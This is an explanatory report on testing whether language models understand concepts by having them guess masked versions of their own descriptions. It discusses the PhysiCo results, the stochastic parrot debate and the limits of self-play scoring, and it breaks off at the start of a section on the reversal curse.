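# Testing a language model's understanding by having it recognise concepts from its own descriptions

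## The test and the question it is meant to answer

A describe-and-guess test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understands a concept. The model first describes the concept. The tester then removes the concept's name from the description and asks the model, in a new conversation, what the text is about.

A model asked to describe gravity might write that gravity is a force that pulls objects with mass towards each other, and give an apple falling to the ground as an example. The tester then masks the text by replacing every occurrence of "gravity" and "gravitation" with a placeholder and blanking out Isaac Newton, whose name would give the answer away. The model receives the masked text with a short list of possible answers, and passes if it picks gravity. This example follows *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025), which introduced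 PhysiCo, a set of tasks on school physics. The test has two roles, a describer and a guesser, and when one model fills both in separate conversations, this is called self-play.

Some researchers take passing the test as a sign that the model knows what it is talking about. Whether they are right depends on how the model produces text and on what "knowing" means.

### What a language model is, and what it carries over

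A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the model's internal numbers, called parameters. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. Developers train current chatbots further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems with checkable solutions. Many chatbots also accept images.

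A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. It appears to remember a conversation because the chat software sends it the transcript with every new message. The test therefore needs a fresh conversation. If the first one were still attached, the guesser could find the word "gravity" a few lines up, and a correct answer would show only that it can copy. Some chat products also insert notes from earlier conversations into later ones, so a careful tester switches that feature off. Even in a fresh conversation, the describer and guesser have the same parameters. They share the same training, including stock examples and favourite phrases, and are more alike in that respect than two pupils from the same class.

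A good description of a concept is weaker evidence that a model understands it than it looks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) points out that training combines everything that makes a continuation likely into a single score. A sentence about gravity may be likely because thousands of writers have used nearly the same words, or because the model has built up some internal record of how mass, distance and attraction are related, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

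Asking the model directly whether it knows what gravity is doesn't help much either. Teachers have the same problem with students. In a 2002 article about what students know of their own thinking, the educational psychologist Paul Pintrich described a student who wrongly believes he understands a text and so never goes back to it. That student would sincerely say he understood the text, so his answer is little evidence that he did.

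### Working senses of "understanding"

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) give an exact definition of understanding in *Climbing towards NLU*. They start from a set *E* of expressions in a language and a set *I* of communicative intents, the things a speaker wants to get across. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, containing the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which expression *e* can serve to evoke intent *i*, and understanding as retrieving *i* given *e*. In their account, intents are about something outside language, such as a window someone wants opened, a bank account or an imagined world. The definition is clear but hard to turn into a test, because nobody can observe *i* directly. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* raises this objection and looks to the classroom instead for a way to test understanding.

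Teachers have long had to measure understanding indirectly. They often ask pupils to explain an idea in their own words, because a pupil can repeat a textbook sentence from memory alone but needs something more to rebuild it. The fullest system of this kind is Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, began it with a group of colleagues in 1949 so that universities could exchange exam questions, and they published it in 1956. Another group revised it in 2001. Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) lists the six revised levels, from simple to complex, as Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Bloom's group had considered using the word "understand" but dropped it. Teachers who said they wanted pupils to "really" understand turned out to mean anything from the second level to the fifth.

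Four senses from the lower half of this scale are enough for most of what testers ask of language models.

| Working sense | Level in the revised taxonomy | A task on gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a definition | Remember | State what gravity is |
| Rephrasing it | Understand (interpreting) | Explain gravity without the textbook's wording |
| Telling cases apart | Understand (classifying) | Say which is due to gravity: a falling apple or a nail drawn to a magnet |
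| Applying it | Apply | Work out what happens to the pull between two bodies when their distance doubles |

In the 1956 version, each level had to be mastered before the next. The revision relaxed this requirement and let neighbouring levels overlap. Krathwohl notes that explaining something (Understand) can be harder than carrying out a routine procedure (Apply). A model that fails an easy application task may therefore still pass a demanding explanation task, and the taxonomy does not justify inferring one result from the other.

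People can remember material without being able to use it. Richard Mayer, who worked on the revision, described an invented pupil named Becky who reads a chapter on electrical circuits and memorises the key facts. She can list the components of a circuit but cannot diagnose a fault in one, which Mayer called rote learning. Her classmate Carla, who tried to make sense of the chapter, can also diagnose the fault, but she remembers only as much as Becky, so a test of recall would not distinguish them.

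A describe-and-guess test measures skills low on the scale. The describer recalls a definition, rephrases it and supplies examples. If the guesser has a list of answers, it only needs to recognise the right one, which Pintrich considers easier than recall because it involves discriminating among alternatives rather than searching memory. Neither role requires the model to apply the concept. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* accordingly classes recalling and rephrasing as "low-level" understanding and uses a different kind of task for applying and the levels above it.

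Classroom methods are also difficult to apply to models for another reason. Mayer counted finding an example of a concept as a sign of understanding, but the sample task required an example that appeared neither in the textbook nor in class. A teacher can check this because they know roughly what the pupils have read. A language model was trained on a good part of what people have published, including a great many explanations of gravity that people wrote in their own words, most of which mention the falling apple. Rephrasing is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a fourteen-year-old, though it is hard to say how much weaker without knowing what was in the training text.

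### The stochastic parrot dispute

The best-known version of the argument that a model's fluent text shows no understanding is a story by Bender and Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

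The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for help making a weapon out of some sticks. In the story, the octopus cannot help, because it has learned which forms of words follow which but not what they refer to. A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's messages.

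Bender and Koller conclude from this that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot in principle learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They borrow an illustration from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who speaks no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because the definitions are also in Chinese. The illustration raises a concern about the describe-and-guess test, which likewise goes from a word to its definition and back.

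A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the objection its name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, with no reference to meaning. They added that a text's coherence depends on its readers, who build a picture of the author behind any text and do so just as readily when there is no author.

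Bender and Koller also warned that a model can do well on a test of understanding without understanding, and they cited a 2019 experiment by Niven and Kao as evidence. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had done surprisingly well on a test of reading arguments. Niven and Kao added altered copies of the test items with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer. BERT's score fell to the level of random guessing. BERT is a small and old model by now, but the lesson about test design still applies.

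Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that a system that also learns from images, or from data that spell out relations of meaning, might acquire some meaning. Most current chatbots get such training, so the argument in its strict form no longer covers them. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered a plea for help against a bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice, but their success does not refute the claim about text alone, because their training has changed in kind as well as in size.

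A more direct reply rejects the parrot argument's definition of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes in a survey of the debate that the argument works only if a word's meaning lies in its link to something outside language. Conceptual role semantics, a theory in the philosophy of language, holds instead that a concept is defined by the part it plays in inference. Having the concept of gravity involves, among other things, inferring "this attracts other masses" from "this has mass", and "it will fall" from "I let go of the cup". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this theory to language models in 2022. If they are right, text may be a rich source of meaning, because it contains many traces of its writers' inferences.

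Some evidence fits the reply. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared how language models arrange words internally with how Wikidata, a large public database of facts, connects the corresponding entries. They fitted a mapping between the two arrangements on 16,000 common words and tested it on 4,000 others. For the best model, more than six words in ten landed among the 50 nearest neighbours of the correct position, compared with about one in eighty for random placement. Larger models generally did better. Bender and Koller had already argued, however, that similarity between words only weakly reflects meaning. The finding also does not show that a model can use the concepts it organises in this way.

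Zimmerman and colleagues tested behaviour by describing invented languages to several models, giving rules but no sample sentences. They chose rules that made correct answers unlikely given the surface patterns of ordinary text. The models' answers shifted in the direction the rules required, and some models exactly matched the answer key on difficult translations. This is evidence against the strongest version of the parrot claim, that surface patterns explain everything. The experimenters do not claim that the models have human-equivalent understanding, and performance varied a good deal between models.

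*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) criticises this reply. It grants, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role semantics is right about logical words, where the theory applies most naturally. The meaning of "and" may well consist in rules such as inferring "A" from "A and B", because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world. The theory needs more support for a word like "gravity", which does refer to something.

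Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. In a survey that Christiansen and colleagues cite, 51% of respondents accepted that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. A textbook from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still calls the field deeply divided. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models that reason step by step are no longer mere parrots, though they may reason well without fully understanding the concepts involved.

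What a describe-and-guess test can show depends on which theory of meaning is right. If meaning requires a link to the world, no score on the test can establish understanding, because both steps use only text. If meaning is a matter of inferential role, connecting the word "gravity" with mass, attraction and falling apples is already part of having the concept, and the remaining question is how many such connections a model has and whether it can use them. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, adds a caution that applies to both theories. Reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient, since one can imagine an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible question with a sensible answer. To rule out such a table, researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

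### Three abilities that share a name

People use "self-recognition" and "self-evaluation" for several things a model might do with its own output, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **Naming the concept.** The model reads its masked description and says that it describes gravity. Who wrote the text is irrelevant to the answer, and a masked encyclopedia entry would serve as well.
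- **Authorship recognition.** The model says whether it wrote a given text, whatever the text is about. A model could pick out its own style in a description of gravity that is wrong from beginning to end.
- **Agreeing with an earlier answer.** The model gives a falling apple as an example of gravity and later, in a new conversation, judges whether a falling apple is an example of gravity. It can be consistent and mistaken, if it makes the same error twice.

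This report is about naming the concept, and the other two abilities help to find the limits of that ability. Experiments on authorship recognition bear on whether familiar phrasing helps a model guess from its own text. Checks for agreement can reveal when a model names a concept correctly but then rejects its own example of it. Such failures belong with what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkins, cases in which a model answers the usual test questions about a concept correctly but then fails to use it.

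## How a model is tested on its own description, step by step

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* contains a describe-and-guess test that the researchers call a self-play game. Their main interest was a harder task that shows physics concepts as coloured grids. To interpret a failure on the grids, they first had to establish that the models could describe the same concepts correctly in words. Free descriptions are difficult to grade automatically, so the researchers built the game to grade them.

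### Why matching words is a poor way to grade

A common way to grade generated text is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), a widely used score of this kind, comes from machine translation. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* words in a row. For runs of one to four words, the usual setting, the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes to

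BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*ₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "inertia is the resistance of an object to a change in its motion". A pupil who writes "a moving body keeps its velocity until a force acts on it" has the right idea, but the sentence shares only "a" and "its" with the reference and no pair of neighbouring words, so *p*₂ is 0 and the whole score is 0. Another pupil wrongly writes "inertia is the resistance of an object to a change in its temperature". Only the last word differs from the reference, so the score is (12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10)^(1/4), or about 0.91 out of 1.

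The problem extends beyond this extreme example. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, BLEU is often close to zero even for good text when the task is open-ended and there is only one reference. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a report on a contest for programs that turn data into sentences, compared word-overlap scores with people's ratings of the same texts. All the correlations were below 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The survey *Text Generation* (2024) notes that researchers still use such scores because they are cheap and easy to apply.

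Descriptions of physics concepts are particularly hard to score against a reference answer, because each concept has many correct examples. A falling apple, the Moon's orbit and a ball rolling down a slope all illustrate gravity, and a good description may use any of them. The PhysiCo researchers therefore relied mainly on human graders and added the self-play game as an automatic check. The game needs no reference answer, because a description does well if the model that wrote it can identify the right concept from it, whatever the wording.

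### From the concept to the score

The researchers chose 52 concepts from the high-school curriculum, 27 for developing their tasks and 25 for final testing. Most are textbook topics, such as buoyancy, refraction, nuclear fission and the Doppler effect. A few are everyday words, such as "cut", "move" and "splashing", for which it is less obvious what a good definition should contain.

The prompt assigns the describer the role of a physics expert, names the concept and requests a comprehensive definition "with the key properties or key examples included". A model that follows this request writes several paragraphs, which give the guesser much more information than a one-line definition would.

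A person then masks the text by hand, using two placeholders. One replaces the concept's name and its synonyms, including parts of the name. For example, the researchers masked "interference" on its own in a description of wave interference. The other placeholder replaces closely related terms that would reveal the answer, such as "Newton's first law of motion" in a description of inertia. Masking by hand catches variants that a simple search for the name would miss, but someone has to judge which related terms are too revealing.

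The same model now receives the masked text with four options, which are the right answer and three other concepts from the researchers' pool. The researchers left out wrong options that could also be defended as right, so they did not offer magnet when the answer was gravity. The prompt presents the task as a game in which the model should pick the closest option and end its response with that choice, so it can reason first.

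The score is the percentage of correct answers. Only the model's final choice counts, though some other tests use the probability a model assigns to each option. Random guessing among four options would score 25% on average. A model that knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would average *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 91.9% would correspond to knowing about 89% of the answers. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the results differed between runs.

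The game must have had more questions than concepts. With 52 questions, one for each concept, a single wrong answer in three runs would lower the average to 99.4%, but GPT-4 averaged 99.8%. The researchers probably reused the sets of options from the grid task, which has between 2 and 12 problems for each concept. If so, a concept with many problems, such as reference frame, counted up to six times as much as nuclear fission, and one confusing description could cause a dozen wrong answers.

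### Inertia with its name removed

The researchers print the masked description of inertia in full, as one example. It first defines the missing concept as the resistance of any physical object to a change in its state of motion. It then links the concept to a law, whose name the researchers masked, and states that law: an object at rest stays at rest, and a moving object keeps a constant velocity, unless a net external force acts on it.

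The text then lists four properties of the missing quantity: it is proportional to mass, it is a resistance to acceleration, everything with mass has it, and it does not depend on surroundings such as temperature or pressure. Next come four examples: a parked car that stays where it is until a force moves it, an astronaut drifting through space, passengers who lurch forward when a car stops suddenly, and dishes that stay on the table when someone whips the tablecloth out from under them. The text ends with a remark about the concept's importance in engineering.

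In this text, the placeholder for the name appears fourteen times, and the placeholder for related terms appears once, in place of the title of Newton's first law. Masking removes names but leaves a lot of familiar wording. The sentence after the masked title gives the law in nearly its textbook form, so anyone who remembers school physics can name the concept from that sentence alone, without working anything out.

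The astronaut example is slightly wrong because it relies on there being "little to no external force" in space. The Earth's gravity is still strong at the height where most astronauts fly, and it bends their path into an orbit. The mistake doesn't affect the guess, since the example still points to inertia. Whether it counts against the description depends on how strict the grader is.

### What people and models made of the descriptions

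The human graders gave a description 0 if it contained any factual error about the concept or an example that did not fit it, and 1 otherwise. Mistakes about other matters, such as a wrong year, did not count. This procedure tests only the describer. Graders penalised errors but gave no credit for detail, so a description that merely called gravity a force of nature would pass. Self-play can catch such a description, because a guesser may not be able to tell which force it means.

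To test the guesser alone, the researchers took definitions from Wikipedia, masked them the same way and had the models choose among four options. The table shows percentages for all three measurements, with standard deviations for those the researchers repeated.

| Model | Descriptions that people judged correct | Correct guesses from Wikipedia definitions | Correct guesses in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
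| Mistral | 92.6 | 81.0 ± 1.3 | 89.2 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3 | 100 | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 97.3 ± 0.3 | 96.0 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95.0 ± 0.9 | 99.8 ± 0.2 |

Mistral and Llama-3 are small models, with about seven and eight billion parameters respectively, that anyone can download. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are commercial models from OpenAI. All four did far better than chance in self-play. The researchers concluded from both the human grades and the self-play scores that the models can produce correct and sufficient information about the concepts.

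A wrong guess does not prove that the description was bad. The graders found no errors in Llama-3's descriptions, yet it named the wrong concept about 8% of the time. Some of these errors probably come from weak guessing, since Llama-3 also missed more than 11% of the Wikipedia definitions, which it did not write. The masking may have caused others, because a person who hides too many related terms can leave a correct text that fits more than one option.

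An accurate description can also lead the guesser to the wrong concept. The researchers noticed that the smaller models sometimes included correct but uncommon facts, such as single-slit diffraction as an example of wave interference. Light passing through a single slit does interfere with itself, so a grader has no reason to mark the example wrong. But diffraction of waves is one of the other 51 concepts, and a guesser may well choose it if it is among the options.

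The human grades are based on few descriptions. Mistral's 92.6% matches 25 correct descriptions out of 27, and no whole number out of 52 gives that figure. The graders therefore probably marked only the 27 concepts in the development set and found two of Mistral's descriptions wrong. A model that got one description in ten wrong on average would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 27 right. If the self-play game covered all 52 concepts, some of Llama-3's wrong guesses may have come from descriptions that nobody graded.

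### Own descriptions and Wikipedia's

Three of the four models did better with their own descriptions than with Wikipedia's definitions, by 8.2 percentage points for Mistral, 3.4 for Llama-3 and 4.8 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did 1.3 points worse. The difference was largest for Mistral, which wrote the weakest descriptions. If Mistral had identified concepts from its own correct descriptions as well as it did from Wikipedia's definitions, and had failed on every incorrect description, it would have scored 0.926 × 0.810, or about 75%. It scored 89.2%. Even if the errors in its descriptions did no harm, its own descriptions were easier for it than Wikipedia's definitions, with which it scored 81.0%.

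This result has several possible explanations. A model's own phrasing may be more familiar to it. Its descriptions also contain the key properties and examples that the prompt requested, while an encyclopedia definition may be shorter or more technical. The masking may also have removed more from one kind of text than from the other. Both the author and the kind of text changed, so these figures aren't enough to separate the explanations. A fairer comparison would give each model descriptions that another model wrote from the same prompt.

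GPT-4 scored 95.0% on Wikipedia definitions, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 97.3%, which is odd if the score measures knowledge of school physics. A few concepts could explain the gap. The grid task has 200 problems for each of its two sets of concepts, and ten of the 200 in the development set are about inertia. If the Wikipedia test were divided the same way, consistently misreading one definition could lower GPT-4's score by five percentage points.

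The researchers also tested recognition with pictures instead of descriptions. They collected 100 pictures of the same phenomena through Google's image search and asked models that accept images to identify each one from four options. OpenAI's GPT-4v and GPT-4o each chose correctly 93.7% of the time, while the open models InternVL and LLaVA scored only 66.3% and 66.7%. The researchers suggest that training data may explain the difference, since developers usually train open models on Wikipedia, but InternVL and LLaVA may never have seen some of these pictures. If so, some of the success with Wikipedia definitions comes from familiarity with the text. The evidence is weak, because the picture test and the text test used different open models.

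### How much of each concept the descriptions covered

Before the test, five annotators listed the core aspects of each concept. For gravity, the list includes the attraction between two bodies, orbits, motion on an inclined plane and objects falling to the ground. Annotators then checked how many of these aspects the models' descriptions mentioned. GPT-3.5's descriptions covered 85% and GPT-4's 90%.

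One of the missing items was that a movable pulley, which travels with its load, works on the same principle as a lever. When the researchers asked "Any more core properties or examples?", most of the missing items appeared. They took this as evidence that the models had the knowledge but had ranked other material higher. A single description is a sample of what a model can produce about a concept, so an omission is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

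GPT-4 left out a tenth of the core aspects and still named the concept almost every time, because a description only has to rule out three other options. One well-known example can be enough, even if the description never mentions the link to pulleys. A description can therefore have real gaps even when the self-play score is near 100%, so a tester who cares about completeness has to measure it separately.

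### Scores near the ceiling

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The GPT-3.5 version is from November 2023 and the GPT-4 version is from April 2024. Developers have since released far more capable models, but a newer model could beat GPT-4's self-play score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. They found signs of this in 29 of 60 widely used tests of language models. To decide whether two scores differ reliably, they estimate the standard error of each score *s* as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *n* is the effective number of questions, and combine the two into a standard error for the difference between the scores.

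Questions about the same concept are not independent, so 52 is a reasonable value of *n* for the self-play game. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. By the usual rule, chance is an unlikely explanation only if a gap is at least about twice its standard error, so the game does not reliably separate even these two models. It does separate GPT-4 from Mistral, which are 10.6 points apart with a standard error of about 4.3. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as *n*, which would make the standard errors larger.

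Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, a saturated score means that models have solved the task. Here, the model had to describe a school physics concept and then use that description to pick the concept out of four options, which GPT-4 could do in 2024.

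## What a right or wrong guess proves

A self-play score near 100% can look like proof that the model understands the concepts. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, use a version of the test to predict when a model will make things up, and write that recovering the concept "reflects the model's adeptness with the concept". Writing the test as mathematics shows how much a correct guess proves about the model's understanding.

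### The test as two functions

The describer is a function *D* that turns a concept *c* into a text *D*(*c*). Masking counts as part of *D* here, to keep the notation short. The guesser is a function *G* that turns a text into a concept. Both involve some chance. If the tester picks *c* at random from the set of concepts, the score estimates

P(*G*(*D*(*c*)) = *c*)

which is the probability that the concept that comes out is the one that went in. In the multiple-choice version, *G* also receives the list of options.

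The formula does not compare *D*(*c*) with a correct description. A perfect score requires only that *D* give each concept a different text and that *G* map each text back to its concept. A list of catalogue numbers would meet these conditions just as truthful descriptions do.

### How much information the text must carry

A high score shows that the description separates the concept from the other options. Information theory measures this in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers are equally likely, so picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits.

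Fano's inequality, a result from the early 1950s, turns an error rate into a statement about information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it in a form that applies directly to the test. If *V* is the true concept, *V̂* the guess, *P*ₑ the probability of a wrong guess and *M* the number of options, then

H(*V* | *V̂*) ≤ H₂(*P*ₑ) + *P*ₑ log₂(*M* − 1)

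The left side is the uncertainty about the true concept that remains once the guess is known. H₂(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and equals −*P*ₑ log₂ *P*ₑ − (1 − *P*ₑ) log₂(1 − *P*ₑ). To see why the inequality holds, suppose someone knows the guess and wants to find the true concept. They can first ask whether the guess is right, which settles H₂(*P*ₑ) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, the true concept is one of the *M* − 1 other options, and finding out which takes at most log₂(*M* − 1) more bits.

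Take four equally likely options and 96% correct guesses, which is what GPT-3.5 scored in self-play. Then *P*ₑ is 0.04, and the two terms are

H₂(0.04) ≈ 0.242 and 0.04 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.063

At most 0.306 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the guess carries at least 2 − 0.306 ≈ 1.69 bits of information about the concept. This information could only have come from the text, and processing a text cannot add information about what it describes (the data processing inequality). So the text must also carry at least 1.69 bits. The same calculation gives 1.98 bits for GPT-4's 99.8%, and exactly 0 for the 25% that blind guessing would score.

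Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler, looser version of the inequality, which guarantees only 0.92 bits at 96% accuracy. It is accurate enough for long lists but too loose for a list of four. Both versions assume that the options give no hint of the right answer. If the right answer usually came first, a guesser could score well without reading the text.

Even 1.69 bits is not much. Picking one concept from all 52 in PhysiCo takes about 5.7 bits, and to do it with 96% accuracy, a guesser would need a text that carries at least 5.2 bits about the concept. More importantly, the bound measures how reliably the text varies with the concept, and a false text can vary as reliably as a true one.

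### A model that swaps fission and fusion

Suppose a model has its concepts mixed up in a consistent way. Let *p* be a permutation, a rule that reassigns the concepts among themselves. Asked about *c*, the model describes *p*(*c*) instead, and when it guesses, it reverses the reassignment:

*D*′(*c*) = *D*(*p*(*c*)) and *G*′(*t*) = *p*⁻¹(*G*(*t*))

The new guess *G*′(*D*′(*c*)) is *p*⁻¹(*G*(*D*(*p*(*c*)))), so the mixed-up model is right about *c* exactly when the original model is right about *p*(*c*). Since *p* only reorders the concepts, the average score over all of them stays the same. (With multiple choice, the lists of options have to be equally hard after the reordering.) There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to reorder 52 concepts, and self-play gives them all the same score as the correct order.

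A model could have the names "nuclear fission" and "nuclear fusion", both on PhysiCo's list, the wrong way round and still pass. In fission a heavy nucleus splits, and in fusion light nuclei join. Asked to describe fission, this model would write that light nuclei join into a heavier one and release energy, as in the Sun. The tester would mask the word "fission" and give the model the description in a new conversation. Because the model associates joining nuclei with the name "fission", it would pick fission and pass. It would also pass on fusion, after describing uranium nuclei splitting in a reactor.

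An outside definition can expose the mistake. Given a masked encyclopedia entry about a heavy nucleus that splits, the model answers "fusion". This only works if fusion is among the options. If the list were fission, gravity, lever and laser, the model would probably choose fission anyway, as the only nuclear process there. The overall score would not raise much suspicion either, because a model that failed only on the two nuclear concepts would still score 96% if all 52 concepts counted equally. To find such swaps, a tester has to look at the results for each concept.

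A description can also be false of its concept without fitting any other. The pupil who wrote that inertia is "the resistance of an object to a change in its temperature" was wrong, but a guesser choosing between inertia, refraction, lever and vortex would very likely pick inertia, because textbooks describe it as resistance to change. Luo and colleagues give a real example from medicine. A user mentioned Skytrofa, a drug that treats short stature due to a lack of growth hormone. GPT-3.5 replied that Skytrofa was a medication for a rare lung disease in which a protein called surfactant builds up in the air sacs.

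That reply is specific enough to point to a single drug. Whether self-play would catch the error depends on where it came from. If GPT-3.5 had improvised the lung disease in that one conversation, it would probably name some other drug when it later read the masked text, and so fail the test. If its parameters linked the disease and the name Skytrofa in both directions, it would name Skytrofa and pass despite the error.

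### Private codes and duplicate newspapers

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of communication in his book *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who can't see the state and must choose an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. With two states and two signals, there are two equally good perfect codes: signal *a* for state 1 and *b* for state 2, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) singles out the existence of alternatives that are in some sense equally good as a feature of conventionalist theories in general. A describe-and-guess test is a signalling game in which the concept is the state, the masked text is the signal and the guess is the act.

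Lewis was mainly interested in groups, but *Convention for One* (2026) argues that one person can have a convention too. In its example, Kate often wakes at night, takes a pill during one of these wakings, and later can't remember whether she has taken it. She starts tipping over the medicine bottle as a signal to herself. An upright bottle means "not taken", though the opposite code would have worked equally well. Kate needs the convention because she forgets what she has done, and the paper uses this to answer the philosopher Andrei Marmor's claim that nobody needs conventions with themselves because people know their own past behaviour. In self-play, starting a new conversation has the same effect as Kate's forgetting. However, Kate makes up her code as she goes along, whereas the model's parameters do not change between the two conversations, so any private code must already be there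 from training.

A model that swaps "fission" and "fusion" may be mistaken about physics or only about English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that, for Lewis, a language is a function from sentences to meanings, which a community adopts by convention. Nothing in nature requires the word "fission" for splitting. A model that exchanges the two names everywhere may have all the physics right and speak a slightly odd dialect. Another may use the words normally in most contexts but have false beliefs about what happens inside a reactor. Self-play can give both the same score, and a student who takes either model's description at face value will learn something false.

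Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a similar check in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who justifies a translation by looking it up in a dictionary that exists only in that person's imagination. Wittgenstein objects that a justification has to appeal to something independent. He says that consulting one memory to confirm another is like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

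In self-play, the same model describes a concept and then, in a new conversation, guesses it from the description. This can expose a slip in a single description, but not an error that the describer and guesser share. To find a shared error, a tester needs an independent check, such as a textbook, a human grader or, in cross-play, a different model.

### Why a wholesale swap is unlikely, and which errors remain

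A language model is very unlikely to mix up all its concepts. It learns by predicting human writing, in which "fission" often appears near "uranium", "split" and "reactor". A model with the names reversed would predict these passages badly, and training would correct it. PhysiCo also provides direct evidence. All four models did well on Wikipedia's definitions and with the human graders, and a model with thoroughly scrambled concepts would have failed on both. This evidence is convincing, but none of it comes from the self-play score.

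A model trained on human text can repeat the mistakes people make in writing. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) note in *The Reversal Curse* that models learn to predict what humans would write, not what is true. PhysiCo's list includes the Bernoulli effect, the drop in pressure when a fluid speeds up. In a popular but false account of it, air flowing over the curved top of a wing has farther to go and must move faster to rejoin the air below. Nothing forces the two streams to meet again, and the air on top reaches the rear edge first. A model could easily repeat the false account, and since thousands of writers have linked it to Bernoulli's name, it would also be an excellent clue for the guesser.

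Mistakes are also more likely with obscure concepts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. A model that can't recall the right fact may still write a fluent description, perhaps with details from a better-known related concept.

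The swaps worth worrying about are therefore small ones, involving widespread misconceptions, rare concepts, or pairs that people often confuse, such as mass and weight.

### Reading a wrong guess

A wrong guess doesn't show whether the description, the masking or the guesser was at fault. A description that only calls gravity a force of nature is true but too vague to identify it, because it also fits other forces. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B". The same kind of failure occurs in signalling games when the sender uses a single signal for two states, since the receiver can do no better than guess between them. Similarly, a model that describes both fission and fusion as "a nuclear reaction that releases energy" will be right about half the time when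 both are on the list.

Heavy masking can have the same effect. A text on fission would be hard to tell from one on fusion without the words "uranium", "splitting" and "chain reaction". A tester who suspects this can restore the related terms one at a time and see when the guess changes. The tester can also show the masked text to a physics teacher. If the teacher can't name the concept either, the problem is probably the text rather than the guesser.

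A guesser that must produce a name without a list to choose from may give a near-synonym, such as "gravitational attraction" for "gravity". A program that compares strings of letters will mark this wrong, though it is hardly an error. Luo and colleagues note that a model might answer "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor" instead of "Pepsi". They avoid the problem by searching only for responses that contain the original name and scoring how probable the best of these is. Another solution is to have a person or a second model judge whether the answer means the same thing.

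### The reversal curse

The describer goes from a name to a description, and the guesser goes from a description to a name. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models that can do one often can't do the other, and called this failure the reversal curse.

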